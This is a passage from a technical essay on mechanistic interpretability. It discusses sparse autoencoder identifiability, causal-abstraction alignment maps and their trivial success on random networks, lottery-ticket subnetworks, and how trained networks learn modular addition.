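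If k = 1, every data point lies on one of m lines through the origin. With enough points, the lines are visible in a plot, and no other set of m directions fits. If k = 2, the points lie on planes, one for each pair of directions. The plane for directions 1 and 2 meets the plane for directions 1 and 3 in a line, and that line is direction 1. Larger values of k need a harder proof, but it still recovers single directions from the overlaps between larger flat pieces. If there is no limit on k, the data can fill the whole space, leaving no separate pieces to find.

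The theorem needs two conditions besides sparsity:

- Two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never give the same data point. This holds exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- The data are varied enough. It suffices to have k + 1 randomly drawn examples for every possible set of k directions.

Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with equally sparse codes must then be the original, up to the order and scale of its directions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, where the dictionary is unique up to an error that depends on the noise.

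The condition on the directions is easy to meet. With 768 dimensions and k = 40, for example, almost any choice of directions satisfies it, because random sets of 80 are linearly independent. The condition on the data is much harder to meet. With a dictionary of 4,096 directions, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40, so the guarantee requires about 10⁹⁸ examples. Fewer may well be enough, but the theorem does not cover that case.

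### Whether sparse autoencoders meet the conditions

Recent theoretical results for sparse autoencoders are favourable under idealised assumptions. A Top-k sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries of each code. If it reconstructs the data perfectly, its dictionary must satisfy the condition on sets of 2k directions, according to a 2025 result that *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that sparse autoencoders can fully recover the true features when these are extremely sparse. In that limit, hardly any input activates more than one feature, which is the easy case of lines through the origin. The paper's result for less sparse features is discouraging. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown, but it also has to assume that each data point contains only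 a limited number of them.

Real sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct activations perfectly. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate while activating different features for the same inputs, so agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on which features are active. They also prove that two sparse autoencoders must nearly agree if their errors are small, features that occur together in the data point in clearly different directions, and the features occur in varied combinations. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero along with the error.

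They then measured agreement directly by training the same sparse autoencoder several times with different random seeds. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, standard Top-k autoencoders with k = 40 had a squared error of about 17 per cent of the input's squared length. They paired the most similar directions from two runs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.81, or an angle of about 36 degrees. For a typical input, the runs agreed on roughly 23 of the 40 active features. Allowing features to have negative values raised this to about 31.

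Nelson and colleagues also used noiseless artificial data generated from a known dictionary of random directions. Sparsity and the condition on directions both hold for these data, yet two runs of the standard autoencoder agreed on only about 8 of the 40 active features. Agreement was almost complete when negative values were allowed and the encoder refined its output in several steps. Uniqueness theorems describe exact solutions, but training may stop at something else, so a particular method may fail to find a dictionary even when the data determine it.

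On real activations from Pythia-160M, the improved encoder gave the lowest error but made the runs less consistent. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of a few fixed directions, in which case there is no exact sparse solution to recover. We cannot tell from the experiments which explanation is right, since no one knows the true dictionary of a language model. For the same reason, Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between training runs. Consistent runs might still agree on the wrong features, because they share the same assumptions.

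### Whether uniqueness matters

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses of sparse autoencoders. They argue that if the aim is to uncover a network's true mechanism, two different mechanisms from two runs cannot both be correct. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers a company that files an explanation with a regulator. If an equally defensible analysis would have produced a different circuit, the filing reflects the analyst's choices as well as the model.

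Others reject the demand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each one depends on a level of abstraction. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network and a description in terms of a few high-level variables can both be right. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a single explanation for all purposes, but it does not account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same kind.

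On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and let people control it. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability from the ambitious kind, which aims at complete understanding. Méloux and colleagues, who take the pragmatic view seriously, give an example of how it can change a dispute. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may work by activating normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the network. Defenders of these interventions replied, among other things, that the explanations still predict the network's behaviour and let people manipulate it. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

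Méloux and colleagues also compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions about every experiment. The comparison is only partly apt, because rival explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone has tried. In the example with two copies of the input, interventions on single neurons refuted both of the smaller circuits. A pragmatist who wants predictions about untested situations therefore has reason to care which explanation is right.

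Someone who only wants useful descriptions can drop the fourth premise of the argument, but this weakens the conclusion to the claim that people can find some meaningful description that works. Having many descriptions to choose from makes this claim more likely to be true, but it also makes it harder to show that the meaningful parts belong to the network rather than coming from the person looking for them.

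## Finding structure in networks that never learned it

A researcher who finds a meaningful decomposition of a trained network can check the method by running it on a network with random weights. If the method finds the same kind of structure there, finding it in the trained network is little evidence that training produced it, just as a function's Kolmogorov–Arnold formula is no evidence that the function has special parts. Researchers have run this check on alignment maps and sparse autoencoders, two of the field's main tools, and found that both can give high scores on untrained networks.

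### Matching a network to an algorithm

The alignment maps that Méloux and colleagues tested on XOR networks are based on causal abstraction. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network's internal computation if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". The objects can be written as x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, each 0 or 1. One algorithm for the task first checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and stores the result as B₁, then checks whether x₃ equals x₄ and stores the result as B₂. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.

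Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network by hand that implements this algorithm. In a simplified version, the first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The remaining layers compute |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, where 0 means yes and 1 means no. The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which has the value "same" when the two activations are equal. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂, which follows the same rule.

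On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the network's answer is no. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. If we paste these two activations into the run on the first input, the output becomes |1 − 1| = 0, which means yes. Changing B₁ to "different" in the algorithm also changes its answer to yes, because B₂ is already "different". Interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer, is 100 per cent for this network.

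Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore recode a layer's activations with an invertible function φ, swap some of the recoded numbers, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. They train φ by gradient descent so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's, then measure how often the answers match on new swaps. In a 2024 study, Geiger and co-authors found that no assignment of neurons to variables worked for a network trained on the task with two pairs, but a rotation of the activation space did.

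Most researchers use a linear φ, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction of a network carries over to any invertible recoding of that network. The definition alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one recoding to another.

### Why an unrestricted map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if nothing limits φ, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

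- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

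The second assumption is mild for language models, because transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1 if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it nearly holds in practice.

The proof starts from the fact that a list of inputs gives only a list of activation vectors. We can label each item in a list with its own real number, so φ can recode the vectors so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. We can then compute B₁ from one coordinate by looking up the input it identifies and checking whether that input's first two objects match.

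A swap puts one input's label in the coordinate for B₁ and leaves another input's label in the remaining coordinates. This mixture never occurs in a normal run, so we can choose which activation vector it represents. The two labels determine the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and we let φ⁻¹ map the mixture to an unused activation vector from which the network gives that answer. Such a vector is always available. A small enough change to an activation vector doesn't change the answer, so each answer has uncountably many vectors, and the construction uses only countably many of them.

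In this construction the map computes the answers, and the network only has to be able to output them. With N inputs and one variable there are N² combinations of labels, and φ has to store the right answer for the N² − N that never occur normally. For 1,000 inputs and yes-or-no answers, φ has to store almost a million bits. The outer function in Kolmogorov's formula stores answers in much the same way.

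The fifth assumption is necessary because φ cannot affect what the network does when nothing is swapped. It can affect the result of swaps between different inputs. A network that fails the task falls outside the theorem, but it might still get a perfect score on a test of only such swaps.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The simplest picks out individual neurons, the second rotates or reflects the activation space, and the most powerful is a nonlinear, reversible neural network with any number of layers.

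The first experiment used a small network trained on the task with two pairs, with each object now a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ matched the network well in the first layers but much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network makes the two comparisons early and then combines them. The most powerful map also scored over 80 per cent when the network had random weights.

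In another experiment, the right answer was known because Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use one of two formulas in a particular layer. The formulas, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)", are equivalent but have different intermediate steps. Linear maps gave a perfect score for the formula that the network used, and about 75 or 65 per cent for the other. Nonlinear maps gave perfect or almost perfect scores for both, so those scores could not be used to identify which formula the network had learned.

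The language task uses short texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with words like "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. But with nonlinear maps, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

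The theorem does not guarantee that training can find the map, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes could not find it. One of their algorithms for the task with pairs stores the whole first object as its variable, and all three kinds of map scored about 50 per cent for it. The reversible network could fit 1,000 swaps with over 99 per cent accuracy, but it did not exceed 55 per cent with 1.28 million. We would expect this of a map that has to memorise answers and lacks the capacity to store them all.

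The most useful result is how the maps' scores changed as the model trained. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the language task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps scored close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

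This partly rescues the method. Finding a map that works teaches us nothing about the network if we know in advance that one exists, but we do not know in advance how simple the map can be, and that changed as the model learned. An eight-layer reversible network can compute who gave what to whom without the model's help, while a rotation can compute much less. When a rotation is enough, the model probably computes most of this itself.

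Restricting the maps to linear ones only partly solves the problem, because linear maps can also learn something about the task. They sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions, the width of the largest of these models, has more than 500,000 adjustable parameters. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the trained model encodes the variable linearly, but they admit that they cannot support this intuition with a formal argument.

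Another test separates the trained model from the random one more clearly. In the main experiment, the swaps used to train the map and those used to test it contained the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the two, even a nonlinear map failed on the random model. On the trained model it still scored 100 per cent, and a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently learned facts about particular names, while the trained model handles new names the same way as old ones.

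### Subnetworks and features without training

Searching for circuits carries a similar risk. In 2020 Eran Malach and colleagues proved the strong lottery ticket theorem, which states that a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network with bounded weights. Deleting the other weights produces this subnetwork without any change to the weights that remain.

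The proof works by providing many random candidates for each weight of the smaller network and deleting all but a suitable one. If the candidates are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, about 460 of them give a 99 per cent chance that one lies within 0.01 of the desired value. Later proofs need far fewer candidates because they keep several whose sum is close to that value, and even twenty candidates have over a million subsets. The choice of what to delete contains the information about the smaller network, much as the map contains the answers in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

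The existence of a subnetwork that performs a task is therefore no evidence that the full network learned it. This objection applies less to circuit research, which usually looks for a subnetwork that reproduces what the full network already does, whereas the subnetwork in the theorem does something the full random network does not. Still, an automated search that can delete thousands of components might create a behaviour that the full network lacks. Running the same search on a random network would help to show whether it does.

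For sparse autoencoders, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison directly. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the activations of several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn so as to keep the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
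- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used a language model to score them. For each feature, the model wrote an explanation from examples of text that activated it, then used that explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination.

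In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of both versions roughly equally well. The scores differed more in small models, where features from the random versions scored lower. This agrees with a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

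The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. In the random models, a typical feature responded to one word, such as "trainers" or "tasks", wherever it appeared. Such a feature is very easy to explain, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but not of the random ones. Some features in the trained model responded to many different words that fitted a single explanation. The average score hides this difference because it measures how well an explanation fits a feature, not how much computation produced it.

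The features that autoencoders find in random models can reflect real structure in the input. Each word is rare in ordinary text, so language is already sparse before a network processes it. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of equally few directions. A random layer can therefore preserve the sparse structure of its input, and an autoencoder can find it. Experiments on artificial data suggest that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. In an earlier study of chess, where useful concepts are not tied to particular tokens, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

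A follow-up study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the language model trained and randomised the autoencoder. It compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds. One had fixed random directions in its decoder, and another had fixed random weights in its encoder, which largely determined when each feature was active. In the third, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether changing features edits the model's knowledge precisely, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

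The third kind is less random than it may sound, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. But the results show that an autoencoder can score high on the usual tests without learning its directions freely.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, one widely used type of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A Top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, the Top-k autoencoder recovered 43 per cent and the three other types 7 to 9 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions,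 even when the right ones exist.

### Whether to allow only linear maps

A common reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps. A rotation has too few parameters to store an answer for every pair of inputs, so the proof no longer works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a representation more strictly, requiring maps that are linear in both directions and never make a vector longer.

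This restriction makes sense only if networks do encode their variables linearly, which is the linear representation hypothesis. One reason to expect this is that a layer typically begins by computing weighted sums, so it can easily read a property that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues also list many studies that used linear maps to locate variables in language models, in tasks including arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and grammar. These studies are good evidence that many variables are encoded linearly, but they could not have found any that aren't, because they assumed linearity from the start.

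The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. In some of them, a vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position. Two occurrences of the same symbol therefore lay on the same line, and no linear subspace belonged to one position alone.

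Other cases are harder to classify. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello and found that it seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear encoding by describing each square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. An apparently nonlinear encoding may mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle needs two dimensions, but a linear map can isolate the plane it lies in. Sutter and colleagues cite the circle and the helix as evidence against linear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues describe the features behind the circle as linear but multidimensional.

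In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a large pretrained language model. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites more recent studies that point to complex encodings, and recommends trying more expressive maps when linear ones fail. It also shows that even linear maps can find "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More expressive maps make this more likely. In one case, a map made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

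Linearity is therefore a sensible first assumption for language models, but a linear map can miss a real variable or indicate one that is not there.

### Complexity charges and random controls

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. They faced the same problem earlier with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property on its own, even if the network doesn't use it. To address this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang also trained probes on arbitrary labels to measure how much the probes could memorise. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used description length.

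For alignment maps, a description length would add the bits needed to specify the map to the bits needed to correct its remaining errors. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof would then not shorten the description, because specifying it takes about as many bits as listing the answers it stores. But the length of a map depends on the code used to describe maps. A code designed for matrices describes rotations in few bits, and another code might describe a small reversible network in fewer. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way yet to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy should justify.

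Random controls are easier to apply. A researcher can train the same kind of map on a trained model and on a random one, and count only the difference in scores as evidence of learning. On Sutter and colleagues' language task, the difference is clear with a linear map but almost disappears with an eight-layer one. A random transformer preserves much of the structure of its input, so a small difference may mean that the method has found real structure that the trained model preserves too. Using a random language model tests what a method can find without learned weights, while handicapping an autoencoder tests how much the method's score depends on its own learning.

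### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers had already met the same problem. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on a simple definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects implement every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. A rock, for example, passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first with the automaton's first state, the second with its second state, and so on, the rock has gone through the automaton's whole run. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

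David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and those parts would also behave correctly in situations that never arose. The labels on the rock match the computation's sequence but fail this test because they do not determine what would have happened with a different input. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument because its alignments do get the effects of interventions right.

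They nevertheless accept a permissive definition. On their account, a system implements a computation if we can recode its variables invertibly and then group them so that the causal structure of the computation appears. The choice of which recodings to allow is separate, and they are willing to allow any, because even a complicated map gives someone who has it real control over the system. That person can set one variable at a time and get the result the algorithm predicts.

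They illustrate the drawback with a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit computes B₁, but it computes the final answer in a single step from all four inputs, without separately checking whether the second pair matches. We can still recover B₂ from B₁ and the answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must also match. Recoding the circuit this way turns it into the algorithm with two comparisons. But to set B₁ in the recoded version, we have to replace the function that computes the circuit's answer, not just change a value.

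Geiger and colleagues argue that this circuit does implement the algorithm, which many people would deny, but that the algorithm may explain little about the circuit. A good explanation should help us predict what a system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child solves the task for shapes and faces by making two comparisons. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect her to solve the task with arrows. If she had instead memorised a table of answers for shapes and faces, we would have no reason to expect this.

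In the experiment with new names, the alignment carried over in the trained model but not in the random one, which supports this standard. However, Geiger and colleagues overstate one point in their favour when they write that reversible networks could not learn the maps. This holds for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the maps for other algorithms could be learned even on random networks.

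The fifth premise of the argument from decomposition theorems is that the network's mechanism follows the decomposition. Under the permissive definition, a network that meets Sutter and colleagues' assumptions would follow every algorithm for its task at once, so the premise is too easy to satisfy. It is informative about a particular network only if the match also predicts behaviour that wasn't used to find the match.

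Some evidence suggests that linear maps can meet this standard. Jing Huang and colleagues located variables in language models and used them to predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. The predictions worked in cases that could mislead other methods. Geiger and colleagues expect the right class of maps to vary between systems and tasks, and think choosing it will require knowing more about how each system learns.

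## Which decomposition training produces

In a few small networks, researchers can see which of many possible mechanisms training has built. The best-studied example is modular addition, addition that wraps around, as on a clock where three hours after ten is one. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. It could use a complete table of answers, or add the numbers and subtract p if the sum is p or more, but trained networks often use trigonometry instead.

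### Adding by rotation

Researchers became interested in such tasks because Alethea Power and colleagues found in 2022 that small transformers could memorise examples of modular arithmetic quickly but began to solve new ones only much later, and then quite suddenly. They called this grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a training aid called a unified factored organizer, describes a typical run. A transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. It solved at least 99 per cent of the training problems after fewer than 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on the other half.

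Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what small transformers compute when they have grokked modular addition. Such a network represents each number a as a point on a circle,

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p,

and k is a whole number that sets how many times the points go round as a runs from 0 to p. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles by means of the identities

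cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong ones. If p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the two numbers next to it score 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles with different values of k and add up the scores. With k = 3, 17 and 44, for example, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

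Nanda and colleagues confirmed this mechanism by ablation, deleting parts of the computation and measuring the effect. Any pattern over the numbers 0 to p − 1 is a sum of waves of different frequencies, so they could delete chosen frequencies. Lecture slides from 2026, also titled *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error with only the key frequencies, and excluded loss is its error without them. Well before the network starts to solve new problems, restricted loss begins to fall and excluded loss rises, as the network moves from memorised answers to the trigonometric method. Its performance on new problems jumps only in the last phase of training, when it also loses the memorised answers.

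The result fits the program-synthesis hypothesis, but it also shows that the training data alone don't determine which method the network uses. The network answers the training problems correctly both early and late in the same run, but by two different methods.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also differ after they have learned the whole task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A similar network with its attention held constant also placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

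This second method, the Pizza, starts by averaging the two points. On a twelve-hour clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 12 and 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie in the same direction from the centre. Some other pairs with this sum, such as 6 and 7, have midpoints in the opposite direction. All the midpoints for one answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to find that line, like finding the right pair of opposite slices in a pizza.

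The midpoints lie at different distances from the centre, though. The distance is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre itself, and so is the midpoint for 2 and 8, which have a different sum. A single pizza cannot separate such pairs. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance from the centre.

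The extra factor makes the two methods easy to tell apart. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. This measure is 0 if the difference completely determines the score. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance of its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The constant-attention network was right on 32.8 per cent of problems with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because different circles fail on different problems. The standard network was always right with three.

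The architecture helps explain which method a network learns. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from units that replace negative numbers with zero. As Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, they saw sharp transitions between the methods. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in circles.

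Whether Clock and Pizza count as different methods depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that a whole number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders on division by 3 and by 5. The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but a neuron whose activity rises and falls 15 times between 0 and 59 responds to roughly every fourth number. Its activity therefore approximately indicates a remainder on division by 4, and groups of neurons with other frequencies narrow the answer down. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani likewise describe transformers and recurrent networks as eventually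 converging on a Fourier strategy, which is one built from waves.

Clock and Pizza networks both use waves and combine several frequencies, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we have to know which algorithm it uses. If we remove all but one circle, a Pizza network fails on pairs of numbers with certain differences between them, whereas a Clock network's accuracy does not depend on the difference.

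### From what is possible to what training selects

The trigonometric identities prove that a network can add by rotation, but they give no reason to expect that training will produce one that does. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) calls the waves Fourier features and notes that their ability to represent modular addition "does not imply that the training dynamics must discover them".

In 2023 Depen Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem about the networks with the largest margin, which training tends to favour. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one, on the problem where this gap is smallest. Larger weights can increase the margin of any network that is always right, so the theorem compares networks whose weights have the same total size. It shows that in every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single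 frequency.

The neurons in this theorem square their inputs, and the algebra shows how they can add. A neuron that receives one wave from each number computes

(cos(wa + θ) + cos(wb + φ))²,

where the phases θ and φ shift the two waves along. Multiplying out the square gives a cross term,

2cos(wa + θ)cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + θ + φ) + cos(w(a − b) + θ − φ),

whose first part depends on a and b only through their sum. The quarter-square method of multiplying relies on the same trick. If the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + θ + φ), its contribution to the score includes half of cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock's score. Every neuron with this frequency contributes the same useful term, whatever its phases. The unwanted terms depend on the phases and cancel if these are varied enough. By the theorem, the output phase in a margin-maximising network must be the sum of the two input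 phases, exactly as this requires.

The theorem has demanding conditions. It requires an odd prime p, training data that include every possible pair of numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons (232 for p = 59) and no bias terms. It also defines the total size of the weights in a special way, as the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. The link with training is indirect. If training penalises large weights very slightly, the networks with the lowest possible loss approach the largest margin, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the lowest loss. The theorem's best networks also use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, which is 29 for p = 59, whereas the transformers that researchers reverse-engineered rely on a handful.

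Still, Morwani and colleagues showed that every network that is optimal in a certain sense has single-frequency neurons. The argument for meaningful parts requires this kind of claim, because an existence theorem would guarantee only that some network with such neurons can do the task.

Later work studies the course of training instead of its ideal endpoint. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the leading terms of the gradient from statistics of the training data to explain why certain waves grow. It criticises an earlier analysis for writing the weights as sums of waves from the start, which presupposes that waves are the right description. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains, neuron by neuron, how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. On this account, the task and the architecture favour waves, but which waves a network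 learns depends partly on its random starting weights.

### Simple in what sense

A more general hope is that training tends to produce simple solutions, which is called simplicity bias. Part of this bias is present before training. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a small network with seven binary inputs. Of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of these inputs, the ones that came up most often had short descriptions. This helps to explain why networks generalise, but a network can still compute a simple function by a complicated mechanism.

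Research on grokking suggests why training may favour one mechanism over another. Barez and colleagues report an explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which memorising and generalising circuits compete under weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights during training. A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it needs more weight as the training set grows. A generalising circuit needs about the same weight for any number of examples, so it needs less than the memorising circuit once the training set is large enough. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if they continued its training on a small enough data set, and they confirmed it.

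"Simple" here means achieving the same scores with smaller weights. The preference for smaller weights depends on the amount of data, and it doesn't necessarily favour parts that people can understand. In modular addition, it happened to lead to a method that mathematicians recognised.

### Traces of Kolmogorov's construction

Freedman and Mulligan looked for traces of Kolmogorov's construction in ordinary networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of up to 32 neurons. They looked for the pattern in his proof, where most inner sums are constant near any given point, but which ones are constant varies from point to point.

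They used the Jacobian, a table with one row for each hidden neuron and one column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which that neuron's output changes as that input changes, and the entries depend on the point where they are measured. In Kolmogorov's construction with two inputs and five terms, at least three of the five rows are zero at almost every point.

Real slopes are rarely exactly zero, so Freedman and Mulligan counted a row as zero if its average size fell below a cut-off that very few rows had fallen below before training. They distinguished rows that are zero for nearly all inputs, which indicate dead neurons, from rows that are zero for only some inputs, as in the construction.

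They also measured minors, the determinants of small square blocks of the Jacobian. For three neurons and three inputs, the determinant measures how much the neurons stretch or squash a tiny cube of inputs. The determinant is zero if any of the three neurons is locally constant. There are 4,960 ways to choose three neurons out of 32, and in the ideal construction at most one choice gives a nonzero determinant at a typical point. Minors are concentrated if most are close to zero and a few are very large.

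Each network was trained on one of three targets. The first was the product of sin(πx) over the three inputs, a smooth function similar to logical XOR. The second was a linear function, and the third was a random value for each example, which left nothing to learn. At the strictest cut-off, about 0.03 per cent of the sets of three neurons would count as zero by chance. The observed figure was 2.07 per cent for the sine product, 0.03 per cent for the linear function and 0.05 per cent for the random values.

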